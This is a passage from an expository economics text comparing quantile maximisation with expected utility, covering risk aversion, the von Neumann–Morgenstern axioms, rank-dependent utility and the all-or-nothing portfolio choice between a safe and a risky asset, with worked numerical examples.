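The word "strictly" in the last two statements corrects the original, which allows indifference. The equivalence can fail when an investor is indifferent between two portfolios. Let X pay 100 with probability 0.7 and 150 otherwise, and let Y pay 50, 100 or 150 with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Y is a quantile-preserving spread of X. An investor with τ = 0.9 values both at 150 and so likes X at least as much as Y, but the more cautious investor with τ = 0.5 values X at 100 and Y at 150, and so prefers Y.

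### Rostek's reading: aversion to downside risk

Rostek also uses the single-crossing condition, but calls the risk it measures downside risk. The riskier gamble is at least as likely to end below any threshold up to the crossing point, and investors with a low τ are averse to this. Rostek describes τ as a global index of this aversion because it applies to both large and small gambles, doesn't depend on wealth and ranks any two quantile maximisers. The Arrow-Pratt measures have none of these properties in general. For example, they could not rank Ann and Bob, whose absolute risk aversion crossed at a wealth of 100.

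The independence from size and wealth follows from monotone invariance with a straight-line function. For any fixed amount b and any k > 0,

Q_τ(b + kW) = b + k × Q_τ(W).

Adding a fixed amount to wealth therefore leaves the risk premium unchanged, and doubling a bet doubles the premium. At any level of wealth, an investor with τ = 0.25 would pay 20 to avoid a bet with equal chances of winning or losing 20, and 2 to avoid the same bet with stakes of 2. An investor with log utility and wealth of 100 would pay 2.02 and 0.02 respectively. Among expected-utility maximisers with a smooth utility function u, only those with linear u have both constant absolute and constant relative risk aversion, and their risk premium is always zero.

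As the model predicts, the estimated τ did not shift when de Castro and colleagues modestly changed the stakes in their experiment. The independence from wealth holds only if the rest of the investor's wealth, b, is certain. If b is a random salary, the quantile of total wealth is generally not the sum of the quantiles of its parts.

The term "downside risk" can mislead because it suggests a dislike of large losses, whereas a quantile does not depend on how far wealth falls below it.

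### Why no τ dislikes every mean-preserving spread

An expected-utility maximiser with a concave u never gains from a mean-preserving spread, but a quantile maximiser with any τ strictly between 0 and 1 gains from some such spreads.

To see why, start from a sure amount m. Choose a probability p smaller than τ and a loss a > 0, and consider a gamble that pays

m − a with probability p, and m + a × p/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p.

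A two-outcome gamble with mean m is a mean-preserving spread of the sure amount m. If the probability p of the lower outcome is less than τ, the gamble's τ-quantile is the upper outcome, which is more than m, so the quantile maximiser strictly prefers the gamble to the sure amount.

Suppose an investor with τ = 0.25 can keep a sure 100 or accept the gamble with p = 0.1 and a = 60, which pays 40 with probability 0.1 and about 106.67 with probability 0.9. The gamble's mean is 100 and its 0.25-quantile is about 106.67, so the investor accepts. An investor with log utility values the same gamble at about 96.7 and declines.

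If the mean stays at 100, making the loss worse makes the gamble more attractive to the τ = 0.25 investor. When the bad outcome is 0 instead of 40, the good outcome must rise to 111.11, and the investor values the gamble at that amount. If the probability of ending with nothing is 0.24, the good outcome is 131.58, and the investor would choose the gamble over a sure 131.

The mirror case needs a p of at least τ, which makes the lower outcome the τ-quantile. For example, a gamble that pays 95 with probability 0.95 and 195 with probability 0.05 again has a mean of 100, but its 0.9-quantile is 95, so an investor with τ = 0.9 prefers the sure 100. Some papers nevertheless describe an investor with a high τ as a risk taker. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (2025), for instance, associates τ = 0.9 with optimism and a preference for higher risk.

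Both constructions work for every τ strictly between 0 and 1, so every such investor accepts some fair gambles and rejects others. Only investors at the extremes are consistent, because a mean-preserving spread can never raise the worst outcome or lower the best one. An investor with τ = 0 therefore never gains from such a spread, and an investor with τ = 1 never loses from one.

All of this is consistent with Proposition 3. The gamble on 40 and 106.67 is riskier than a sure 100 in Manski's sense too, and the curves cross where the gamble's cumulative probability is 0.1. Investors with τ up to 0.1 decline it and all others accept. For an even bet, the cutoff is 0.5. An investor with τ = 0.25 therefore accepts the first gamble and declines the even bet, but never takes more risk than an investor with τ = 0.4 when choosing between two gambles whose curves cross once.

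Rostek argues that the mean-preserving spread is the wrong notion of risk for this model, because the quantile rule also applies where a mean doesn't exist or where outcomes are only ranked categories, such as school grades. This is a good reason not to build the general theory on means, but it is less relevant to an investor, whose outcomes are amounts of money and usually have a mean. Rostek does advise against quantile maximisation wherever the spread of outcomes is a concern.

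### Does the median mark risk neutrality?

Many applications treat τ = 0.5 as the neutral point. In *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution*, this follows from the use of normally distributed returns in the examples. The τ-quantile of such returns is the mean plus z_τ standard deviations, where z_τ is the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution. With a mean return of 3 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, an investor with τ = 0.9 values the asset the same as a sure return of 15.8 per cent. At the median, z_τ is zero, so an investor with τ = 0.5 values the asset at its mean return. Liu and colleagues estimate τ at about 0.41 from US data in a model of consumption and saving. They call this slight risk aversion, which implies a neutral point above 0.41, presumably 0.5.

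Manski sees "no compelling theoretical reason" to single out the median. If neutrality means valuing every gamble at its mean, the constructions above show that no τ is neutral, not even 0.5. A median maximiser values the crash portfolio at 110 and the jackpot at 80, although both have a mean of 100.

Manski points out that the τ-quantile is the best forecast of W for someone who counts each unit of overprediction (1 − τ)/τ times as heavily as each unit of underprediction. Overprediction counts three times as heavily at τ = 0.25, and the two errors count equally at the median. This neutrality applies to forecast errors and doesn't make anyone indifferent between a gamble and its mean.

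A common model of asset prices shows how far the neutral point can move. Suppose that ln W is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An expected-utility maximiser with constant relative risk aversion γ has a certainty equivalent of exp(μ + (1 − γ)σ²/2), and a quantile maximiser has one of exp(μ + z_τσ). The two are equal when

γ = 1 − 2z_τ/σ.

At the median, z_τ = 0 and γ = 1 for any σ. A median maximiser therefore behaves like the log investor for such gambles, and the log investor is risk averse. Risk neutrality (γ = 0) requires a τ somewhat above one half, by an amount that depends on σ.

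| σ | γ that matches τ = 0.25 | τ that matches risk neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 7.7 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.58 |

De Castro and colleagues stress that this translation changes with σ and that a different family of distributions may need a completely new one. The median is a reasonable neutral point for symmetric distributions, where it equals the mean, but for other distributions it is only a convention. Manski's view of the median hasn't changed since 1986. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2026) applies quantiles to the distribution of welfare across people, where a lower quantile expresses more aversion to inequality, and again gives the median no special status.

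### Can one number carry a person's attitude to risk?

Applied work on expected utility also often describes attitude to risk with one number, such as the γ above, but an economist can relax that simplification by choosing a more flexible u. The quantile model has no such flexibility, because τ determines every choice except when there are ties.

If someone declines the gamble on 40 and 106.67 in favour of a sure 100, their τ must be at most 0.1. If the same person prefers a gamble that pays 99 with probability 0.3 and 150 otherwise to a sure 100, their τ must be greater than 0.3. No τ fits both choices, though both are ordinary and the log investor makes them. The person is weighing the size of the possible loss, 60 in the first case and 1 in the second, which a single τ cannot represent.

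A single τ may also fail to describe one decision maker over time. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* applies the quantile rule to the US central bank, using quarterly data from 1954 to 2025. For each period, the researchers find the τ for which the rule gives an interest rate closest to the one the bank set. This τ varies considerably over time. The bank's tolerance for risk may have changed, or the changes in τ may reflect something the model leaves out. We cannot tell which from the interest rates alone.

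Rostek suggests extending the model to several quantiles, so that a person could consider a bad, a typical and a good scenario together. An investor who cares mainly about the 0.25-quantile could then also give some weight to the 0.05-quantile, and so take account of a 10 per cent chance of ending with 40. But someone must choose the weights, and with a weighted average of outcomes the result again depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

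## The axioms each rule keeps and breaks

Expected utility relies on cardinal comparisons, which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from a few axioms about choices between gambles. They proved that anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function u. No utility function reproduces all the choices of a quantile maximiser, so such an investor must break at least one axiom.

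### Order, continuity and independence

The axioms concern mixtures of gambles. The mixture αP + (1 − α)R gives the investor gamble P with probability α and gamble R otherwise. By contrast, an investor who puts half their money into each of two funds gets the average of the two funds' returns. A 50–50 mixture of the funds would give the investor the full return of one fund, chosen at random.

In a common textbook form, there are three axioms:

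- Order: the investor can compare any two gambles, and if P is at least as good as Q and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q and some other mixture of them is worse than Q.
- Independence: P is at least as good as Q if and only if αP + (1 − α)R is at least as good as αQ + (1 − α)R, for every gamble R and every α above 0 and below 1.

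An expected-utility maximiser satisfies independence because the expected utility of αP + (1 − α)R is α times that of P plus (1 − α) times that of R. The R term therefore cancels when comparing two mixtures with the same R and α. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem, describes independence as often the most controversial of the axioms.

A quantile maximiser satisfies the order axiom, as does anyone who ranks gambles by a single number. The trouble starts with mixtures.

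### How a median maximiser reverses a choice

Suppose a median maximiser chooses between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The gamble's median is 20, so the investor takes it. Now suppose each option is mixed with a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing.

| Option | Median before mixing | Chance of nothing after mixing | Median after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
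| 20 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 20 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Sure 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 10 |

The investor now prefers the option built on the sure 10, and this reversal violates independence. An expected-utility maximiser with u(0) = 0 compares 0.6u(20) with u(10) before mixing and 0.48u(20) with 0.8u(10) after it. Mixing multiplies both values by 0.8, so the choice stays the same.

*Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* includes a proof that quantile preferences violate independence for every τ strictly between 0 and 1. Take τ = 0.1 and suppose the gamble pays nothing with probability 0.05. If both options are mixed with a 6 per cent chance of nothing, the gamble's total chance of nothing rises to 0.107, so its 0.1-quantile drops from 20 to 0, while the other option's stays at 10.

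Many people also violate independence, but in the opposite direction. Green and Jullien (1988), in *Ordinal Independence in Non-Linear Utility Theory*, describe the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure amount to a gamble but switch to the gamble once both options carry an extra chance of the bad outcome. A quantile maximiser never makes that switch. If they strictly prefer the sure 10, the gamble's chance of nothing is already at least τ, and adding more chance of nothing can't lower it. The common ratio effect is therefore evidence against expected utility, but it doesn't support the quantile rule.

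### Continuity, and what mixing leaves intact

A median maximiser never finds a mixture of 20 and 0 exactly as good as a sure 10, because the median of the mixture is always 20 or 0. For an expected-utility maximiser with increasing u, some mixture is exactly as good, and its probabilities show how u(10) compares with u(0) and u(20). A researcher who looks for this mixture with a median maximiser will find that the investor switches to the gamble once the probability of 20 exceeds one half. The switch comes at the same point if the sure amount is 1 or 19, so the procedure measures τ and gives no information about u.

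The continuity axiom requires only that one mixture be better than the sure 10 and another worse, so this jump doesn't by itself break it. The axiom fails in a rarer case. Let R be an even bet on 0 or 20, whose lower median is 0. A sure 20 is better than a sure 10, which is better than R. But mixing any positive probability of the sure 20 into R lowers the chance of getting 0 below one half and raises the median to 20, so no mixture of the two is worse than the sure 10.

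Quantile preferences keep some of the structure of expected utility. If two gambles have the same τ-quantile q, every mixture of the two also has τ-quantile q, because both cumulative distributions are below τ at every wealth level under q and at least τ at q, and so is any weighted average of them. The same reasoning shows that the quantile of a mixture lies between the quantiles of its parts, so the investor never gains by tossing a coin to choose between two portfolios. Independence fails only when both gambles are mixed with a third. For example, a sure 20 and the gamble in the table both have a median of 20, but after each is mixed with the 20 per cent chance of nothing, their medians are 20 and 0.

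### Why ordinal rules must be quantiles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a reason to average utilities. A corresponding reason to use quantiles starts from monotone invariance, which means that applying an increasing function to every outcome transforms the quantile by the same function. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, proved that, conversely, any rule that has this property, respects first-order stochastic dominance and meets a one-sided continuity condition must be a quantile.

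Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, strengthened the first condition so that the last two were no longer needed. Applying any continuous function φ that never decreases to a gamble's outcomes must change the gamble's value by the same φ, even if φ has flat stretches. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, a short argument shows why this condition is enough. The earlier gamble, which pays 80, 110 or 130 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, illustrates the argument.

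First, the rule must value the gamble at one of its own outcomes. Suppose it valued the gamble at 120. Some increasing φ leaves the outcomes 80, 110 and 130 unchanged and moves 120 to 125. Applying φ doesn't change the gamble, so its value must still be 120, but the axiom requires 125.

The next step uses flat stretches of φ to merge outcomes. One choice of φ leaves 80 and 110 unchanged and sends 130 to 110. The new gamble has two outcomes, and the rule values it at 80 exactly when it values the original at 80. Merging 80 with 110 shows in the same way whether the rule values the original at 130. The rule's values for two-outcome gambles therefore determine its values for all other gambles. For a two-outcome gamble, only the probability of the lower outcome matters, since rescaling turns any pair of outcomes into any other pair.

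The rule also has a single cutoff for the probability of the lower outcome. Suppose it picks the upper outcome when the lower one has probability 0.7. Then it values the three-outcome gamble at 130, because merging 80 with 110 produces a lower outcome of probability 0.7. Since that value isn't 80, merging 110 with 130 shows that the rule also picks the upper outcome when the lower one has probability 0.2. So if the rule picks the upper outcome at a given probability of the lower one, it does so at every smaller probability. The cutoff is τ, and the value of every gamble is its τ-quantile.

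Chambers had to assume separately that the rule respects dominance, because strictly increasing functions can't merge different outcomes into one. Fadina and colleagues' axiom allows both the lower and the upper quantile. Extending it to increasing functions that jump but are continuous from the left leaves only the lower one. They also show that no rule can follow every increasing function if any kind of jump is allowed. If the value must also follow continuous decreasing functions, then for distributions without gaps only the median remains, since it is the only quantile that treats the good and bad ends of a distribution alike.

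To turn their "one axiom" result into a theorem about preferences, Fadina and colleagues also assume known probabilities, a complete ranking of gambles that depends only on those probabilities, and a certainty equivalent for every gamble. The theorem still allows for someone who is indifferent between all gambles and someone who wants the lowest possible quantile. Assuming that more money is better rules out both.

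Ignoring the tails is a weaker property than being ordinal. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) studies rules whose value stays the same when probability moves only among outcomes above that value or only among outcomes below it. Under mild conditions, this property characterises a wider family than the fixed-τ quantiles, in which τ can vary with the wealth level, so an investor who disregards the size of extreme losses need not have one fixed τ.

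### Where the probabilities come from

So far the investor has known the probabilities. In Savage's 1954 version of expected utility, the investor knows only what each portfolio pays in each state of the world, and the theorem derives their probabilities from their choices. In *Quantiles and Medians*, Chambers shows that ordinal invariance and monotonicity alone give a quantile rule based on a capacity. A capacity assigns an event at least as much weight as any event it contains, but it need not be additive, so these two axioms don't guarantee probabilities.

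Rostek closes this gap with five axioms modelled on Savage's. The central one concerns a pivotal event. If the gamble on 80, 110 and 130 pays these amounts in a recession, a normal year and a boom, the normal year is pivotal for an investor with τ = 0.3. Replacing 80 with 8, or 130 with 1,000, doesn't affect their choices, because the outcomes stay in the same order. Raising 110 to 112 makes the portfolio better for them. For an investor with τ = 0.1, the recession is pivotal.

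Savage finds out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering the same prize on each and seeing which bet they take. This fails with a median maximiser. In Rostek's example, events E and F have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. A prize on either event has a median payoff of zero, so the investor is indifferent and seems to think the events equally likely. Rostek solves this by adding a third event G, with probability 0.25, that can't happen together with E or F. A gamble that loses if E or G happens loses with probability 0.55, and one that loses if F or G happens loses with probability 0.45. The median maximiser strictly prefers the second, which reveals that they think E more likely.

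With this method, Rostek proves that every investor who satisfies the axioms and has τ strictly between 0 and 1 acts on a unique set of probabilities. At τ = 0 and τ = 1, choices depend only on which events are possible, and therefore many sets of beliefs fit the same choices. Earlier derivations of probabilities from choices, such as Machina and Schmeidler's in 1992, relied on conditions that a median maximiser violates.

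De Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, work with finitely many states and assume order, continuity, monotonicity and ordinality. Their ordinality axiom applies directly to preferences. If one portfolio is at least as good as another, it remains so after the same increasing change to the outcomes of both. They value this because it separates tastes from beliefs. When an expected-utility maximiser turns down a bet, an observer can't tell from that one refusal whether u is strongly curved or the maximiser thinks the bet is unlikely to pay. Changing the curvature of u never affects a quantile maximiser's choices, so it can't be confused with a change in beliefs.

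τ expresses attitude to risk, but it can't be separated from beliefs when there are few states. Suppose there are three states with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and τ = 0.5. The investor always values a portfolio at its middle outcome. The choices would be the same if the three states were equally likely and τ were 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. Rostek can identify both τ and the probabilities because that model has infinitely many states, so there is an event of any probability the test requires.

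### Ties between unequal portfolios

A quantile maximiser never strictly prefers a dominated portfolio, but may be indifferent between it and the portfolio that dominates it. Suppose two savings products both guarantee the return of an initial 100. The first pays 100 with probability 0.5 and 120 otherwise. The second pays 100 with probability 0.3 and 140 otherwise. Every expected-utility maximiser with a strictly increasing u prefers the second. A quantile maximiser with τ = 0.1 values both at 100 and is indifferent between them.

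Manski calls this the model's weakness and works out when it occurs. If A dominates B, the investor strictly prefers A exactly when A's probability of ending at or below Q_τ(B) is less than τ. For continuous distributions without gaps, a tie requires the two cumulative curves to touch at height τ, which is unlikely. Ties are common with a guaranteed floor, because both distributions jump at the same wealth level and A and B tie at every τ inside both jumps. The two savings products tie at every τ up to 0.3.

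Manski's repair is an ordered list of quantile levels. The investor compares portfolios at the first level and moves to the next whenever they tie. With 0.1 first and 0.5 second, the savings products tie at 100 on the first level and differ on the second, 100 against 140. Manski and Mullahy explain why this works using Levy and Kroll's 1978 theorem that one distribution strictly dominates another if and only if all its quantiles are at least as high and at least one is higher. The dominating portfolio must therefore be ahead at the first level on the list where the two differ. The list has to be long enough to tell any two distributions apart, and a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1 is enough.

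The repaired rule is still ordinal, but it permits no trade-offs. If one portfolio has a 0.1-quantile of 100.01 and another has 100, the investor takes the first, even if the second is worth twice as much at every higher quantile level. With a complete list, the investor is never indifferent between two different distributions, so a risky portfolio no longer has an exact certainty equivalent. The investor still rejects any sure amount below the portfolio's first listed quantile and accepts any above it.

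### Rank-dependent utility

Expected utility and the quantile rule both belong to a larger family called rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982. It corresponds to the weighted integral over quantiles introduced earlier. For a gamble with finitely many outcomes, the weights come from a function g that rises from 0 to 1. List the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to x_n. The weight on u(x_i) is

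g(F(x_i)) − g(F(x_{i−1})),

where F(x₀) is taken as 0. If g(p) = p, each outcome's weight is its probability, and the rule is expected utility. The quantile rule uses a step, with g(p) = 0 for p below τ and g(p) = 1 from τ upwards.

For the gamble on 80, 110 and 130, F takes the values 0.2, 0.7 and 1. If g is a step at 0.3, all the weight falls on 110. If g(p) = √p, the weights are about 0.45, 0.39 and 0.16, so the weight on 80 is more than twice its probability. If u is also a straight line, as in Yaari's dual theory of 1987, all of the investor's caution comes from g. This investor values the gamble at about 99.9, ten below its mean, and would take a sure 102 instead.

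Green and Jullien give a condition for risk aversion that, for smooth u and g, requires both functions to be concave. When g is concave, the weight per unit of probability never rises as outcomes improve. The step isn't smooth, but it breaks this pattern for any τ strictly between 0 and 1, because the weight is zero for the worst outcomes and then appears all at once. This explains why quantile investors welcome some mean-preserving spreads.

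Among rank-dependent rules, the curvature of u is irrelevant only if g is a single step from 0 to 1. If g(p) were strictly between 0 and 1 at some p, then a gamble paying 0 with probability p and 20 otherwise would have a value strictly between u(0) and u(20). Whether it beats a sure 10 would then depend on where u(10) lies between u(0) and u(20). A rank-dependent rule that is ordinal must therefore be a quantile rule.

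The whole family keeps a weaker form of independence, which Green and Jullien call ordinal independence. If two portfolios have the same outcomes in, say, their worst 20 per cent, replacing those outcomes with another shared set that still ranks worst doesn't affect the choice between the portfolios, because the shared terms cancel, as they do under expected utility. Adding a new chance of receiving nothing can affect the choice, because it pushes the other outcomes up the ranking, where g may weight them differently. In the median maximiser's reversal, it moved the winning outcome from the top 60 per cent of the ranking to the top 48 per cent, so the median became zero.

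### Is it irrational to break independence?

The usual argument for independence is that a choice between two gambles shouldn't depend on what they have in common. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) presents the axiom the same way. In the reversal above, the investor gets nothing whichever option they choose if the 20 per cent event happens, and otherwise faces the original choice between the gamble and the sure 10. It is hard to see why the possibility of that event should change their choice.

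A median maximiser can reply that the shared event matters because their limit applies to the total probability of failure. They want to secure the highest amount they can while keeping the chance of falling short below 0.5. The shared event uses up 0.2 of that limit and leaves 0.3 for the other 80 per cent of cases, which is a failure rate of 0.375 within them. The gamble fails at a rate of 0.4, which was acceptable when the limit was 0.5 but is now too high.

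An investor who chooses this way can lose money if they can choose again after learning whether the event has happened. Suppose they hold the mixture containing the gamble, which they value at 0. They would pay 1 to swap the gamble for the sure 10, because the mixture's median after the fee is then 9. If the 20 per cent event doesn't happen, they hold a sure 9 and would pay another 1 to get the gamble back, because its median after both fees is 18. They then have the original gamble and are 2 poorer. An expected-utility maximiser never makes this pair of trades.

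In de Castro and colleagues' recursive model, the investor avoids such reversals by working backwards. The investor replaces the later choice with its certainty equivalent, here 20, and then compares an 80 per cent chance of 20 with an 80 per cent chance of 10. The investor therefore plans to gamble and later follows that plan. But the total chance of ending with nothing is 52 per cent, so the investor no longer maximises the median of final wealth. One-period portfolio choice has no second trade, so the objection to breaking independence rests on the intuition about common parts, not on a demonstrated loss.

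Manski considers any behaviour rational if it fits a consistent ordering of probability distributions, and adds the requirement that a dominating distribution be at least as good as the one it dominates. Some other theorists hold that anyone who violates the expected-utility axioms would want to correct the mistake once they saw it, and others want to modify the theory in particular respects. On Manski's broader view, expected utility and quantile maximisation are two narrow models among many, and he does not claim that the quantile rule is generally better. This is a fair reply to the charge of irrationality, but it gives an investor little guidance, because looking only at the best possible outcome also meets these requirements.

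Rostek's warning against using the rule where the spread of outcomes matters is more useful for deciding when to adopt it. Rostek gives this warning while discussing the 1999 criticism by Philippe Artzner and colleagues that value at risk fails to reward diversification. Rostek replies that the criticism applies to people who maximise the mean and use value at risk as a limit, for whom one quantile is too crude a measure of risk. A quantile maximiser has no separate wish to diversify that the measure could miss. But most investors care whether a shortfall is 1 or 60, so they need a specific reason to ignore the difference, such as a bill that must be paid in full, where any shortfall is equally bad.

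## One safe and one risky asset: a mixture or all or nothing

The simplest portfolio problem has two assets, such as a one-year government bill and a fund that tracks the stock market. An expected-utility maximiser usually splits the money between them, but a quantile maximiser who can't borrow puts everything into one or the other.

### Why the quantile maximiser doesn't mix

Let R be the risky asset's gross return, R_f the safe asset's, and w the fraction of wealth in the risky asset, which for now must lie between 0 and 1. Final wealth is

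W = W₀ × [R_f + w(R − R_f)].

For a given w, this is a fixed amount plus a multiple of R, so its quantile shifts and scales in the same way:

Q_τ(W) = W₀ × [R_f + w(Q_τ(R) − R_f)].

Q_τ(W) is linear in w. If Q_τ(R) is above R_f, Q_τ(W) increases with w and the best choice is w = 1. If Q_τ(R) is below R_f, the best choice is w = 0, and if the two are equal, every w is equally good. De Castro and colleagues derive this rule by extending Manski's comparison of a sure outcome with a risky one. The investor treats the risky asset as if it paid Q_τ(R) for certain, and has no reason to mix two assets with different certain returns.

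The rule also gives a threshold for τ, which is the probability that the risky asset does no better than the safe one. Q_τ(R) is above R_f exactly when τ is greater than this probability. De Castro and colleagues write instead that the investor chooses the safe asset when τ is below "the magnitude of the risk-free rate". That wording is loose, because a safe rate of 2 per cent would then put the threshold at τ = 0.02, far from the value their formula gives.

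### A safe 2 per cent against a risky 7

Suppose the safe asset returns 2 per cent and the risky asset's return is normal, with a mean of 7 per cent and a standard deviation of 18 per cent. The safe return is 5/18, or 0.278, standard deviations below the risky mean. The threshold, which is the probability that the risky asset returns no more than the safe one, is therefore about 0.39.

For comparison, a mean-variance investor with γ = 3 ranks portfolios by the mean return minus γ/2 times the variance. When returns are normal, this score is the certainty equivalent of an investor with initial wealth W₀ and constant absolute risk aversion a, where aW₀ = 3. In *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets*, Whelan (2026) derives the same kind of mean-variance portfolio from a second-order expansion of a general concave utility function, without assuming normal returns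 or quadratic utility.

| Risky share | 0.30-quantile of return (%) | 0.40-quantile of return (%) | Mean-variance score, γ = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 0.89 | 2.11 | 2.95 |
| 50% | −0.22 | 2.22 | 3.29 |
| 75% | −1.33 | 2.33 | 3.02 |
| 100% | −2.44 | 2.44 | 2.14 |

The investor with τ = 0.30 puts everything in the safe asset, and the one with τ = 0.40 puts everything in the risky asset. The mean-variance investor puts about 51 per cent in the risky asset, which is the mean excess return divided by γ times the variance, or 0.05/(3 × 0.0324).

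A small change in the risky asset's mean return can reverse the quantile investor's choice. If the mean falls from 7 to 6.5 per cent, the τ = 0.40 investor's holding of the asset goes from 100 per cent to zero, while the mean-variance investor's goes from 51 to 46 per cent. In practice nobody knows the mean that precisely. Fifty years of annual returns with a standard deviation of 18 per cent estimate the mean with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The threshold would be 0.44 with a mean of 4.5 per cent and 0.34 with a mean of 9.5 per cent, so an investor whose τ lies between those thresholds has little basis for choosing either extreme.

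### Why an expected-utility maximiser buys at least a little

Border (2018), in *Investment and Risk Aversion*, sets up the same problem for expected utility. Let q = R − R_f be the excess return and x the amount of money in the risky asset. The investor chooses x to maximise E[u(W₀R_f + xq)], and the slope of this objective is

E[u′(W₀R_f + xq) × q].

At x = 0, wealth is certain, so u′ is a constant and the slope is u′(W₀R_f) × E[q]. This is positive whenever the mean return exceeds the safe rate. A small enough investment in such an asset therefore raises expected utility, however risk averse the investor is. Kenneth Arrow reached this conclusion in his 1960s lectures on risk-bearing.

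The reason is that, for a small stake, the mean-variance investor's penalty for risk grows with the square of the stake, while the gain in mean return grows in proportion to it. Putting 1 per cent of wealth into the risky asset above raises the mean return by 0.05 percentage points, and the mean-variance investor deducts only about 0.0005 points for risk. For the quantile maximiser, both effects are proportional to the stake. At τ = 0.30, the same 1 per cent stake raises the quantile by 0.05 points through the higher mean and lowers it by 0.094 points through the wider spread, so even the smallest purchase lowers the quantile.

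Arrow's result depends on u being smooth, which makes the investor nearly indifferent to small risks. Rabin criticized this near-indifference in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, and a kink in u removes it. Suppose an investor counts each unit of wealth below the safe payoff λ times as heavily as each unit above it. In the example, the average gain over the safe return is about 10.0 percentage points and the average shortfall is about 5.0, counting outcomes without a gain or shortfall as zero. If λ is above 2.01, this investor buys none of the risky asset, although its mean return is well above the safe rate.

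A smooth expected-utility maximiser can also put everything in the risky asset. The mean-variance formula gives a risky share of 154 per cent at γ = 1, 51 per cent at γ = 3 and 15 per cent at γ = 10, so an investor who can't borrow holds only the risky asset whenever γ is 1.54 or less. Martin Feldstein argued in 1969 that a log investor facing a lognormal return could easily hold only the risky asset, and *When does ‘All Eggs in One Risky Basket’ Make Sense?* finds that this conclusion hardly depends on which plausible positive distribution one assumes. An all-share portfolio is therefore weak evidence that its owner maximises a quantile.

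The two rules differ more clearly in how the portfolio responds to greater caution. Border shows that, of two risk-averse investors, the one who is more risk averse in the Arrow-Pratt sense never takes the larger position. The expected-utility investor's risky share falls gradually as γ rises. The quantile maximiser's risky share stays at 100 per cent as τ falls, until τ passes 0.39 and the share drops to zero.

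### What it takes to get a mixture

A quantile maximiser puts all the weight on one quantile, but spreading it over several still leads to all or nothing, because every quantile of wealth is a straight line in w, and so is any weighted average of quantiles. *Asset diversification in Yaari's dual theory* (Hadar and Seo, 1995) shows that investors under the dual theory, which combines weighted quantiles with a straight-line u, put all their funds into one of the two assets. For example, an investor who judges a portfolio by the average of its worst 30 per cent of outcomes holds only the safe asset here, because that average is a return of −13.9 per cent for the risky one. The investor would switch to the risky asset only if the average covered about the worst 85 per cent of outcomes or more.

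The axioms lead to the same answer. *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) replaced independence for mixtures of probabilities with independence for mixtures of payments, and a portfolio is a mixture of payments. Suppose an investor prefers the risky asset to the safe one. Mixing each asset with the risky asset in the same proportion must preserve that preference. The risky asset mixed with itself is unchanged, so the investor also prefers the risky asset alone to any combination of the two.

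A curved u doesn't make a quantile maximiser strictly prefer a mixture either, because curvature has no effect when all the weight is on one quantile. Within the rank-dependent family, an investor strictly prefers a mixture only if u is nonlinear and more than one quantile has weight.

### Borrowing

If w can exceed 1, the investor can borrow at the safe rate to buy more of the risky asset. This doesn't change the best portfolio below the threshold, but above it the quantile of return keeps rising with w, so there is no best portfolio. In the example, the 0.40-quantile of return is 2 + 0.44w per cent, which is 2.9 per cent at w = 2 and 6.4 per cent at w = 10.

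The investor has about a 20 per cent chance of losing more than their entire wealth at w = 10, and about a 37 per cent chance at w = 100. The chance never reaches 40 per cent, because the investor does worse than with the safe asset only when the risky return is below 2 per cent, which has a probability of 39 per cent. An investor with τ = 0.40 therefore has no reason to stop borrowing. In practice, they would borrow as much as a lender allowed.

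A higher interest rate on loans creates a second threshold. If the loan rate is 4 per cent, borrowing pays only when Q_τ(R) is above 4 per cent, which requires τ above about 0.43. Investors with τ between 0.39 and 0.43 then hold the risky asset without borrowing, and those with τ above 0.43 again want to borrow without limit.

A risk-neutral investor would also borrow without limit at the safe rate. The mean-variance investor with γ = 1 stops at 154 per cent, because beyond that point the added variance penalty exceeds the added mean return. Border warns that borrowing can take final wealth outside the range where u is defined. Log utility, for example, is undefined for negative wealth, so a log investor must avoid any loan that could leave them in debt.

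### Does a richer investor take more risk?

Initial wealth doesn't enter the quantile maximiser's comparison of Q_τ(R) with R_f, so investors with the same τ choose the same risky share whether they have 100 or a million. If an investor's wealth doubles, they put twice as much money into the risky asset if their τ is above the threshold, and still put in nothing if it is below.

For an expected-utility maximiser, the effect of wealth on the amount invested in the risky asset depends on how risk aversion changes with wealth. With constant absolute risk aversion of 0.03, the investor in the example puts about 51 into the risky asset whether wealth is 100 or 1,000, so the share falls from about 51 per cent to 5 per cent. With constant relative risk aversion, the share stays the same, so the amount grows in proportion to wealth.

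If absolute risk aversion A falls with wealth, the amount in the risky asset rises. Border's proof starts by differentiating the condition that the slope above is zero. This shows that a positive x rises with wealth when E[u″(W)q] is positive. In good states q is positive and the investor is richer, so A(W) is lower than at the safe payoff. In bad states q is negative and A(W) is higher. In both cases,

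A(W) × q ≤ A(W₀R_f) × q.

Multiplying both sides by −u′(W), which is negative, reverses the inequality and turns the left side into u″(W)q. The average of the right side over all states is a constant times E[u′(W)q], which is zero at the optimum, so E[u″(W)q] is at least zero.

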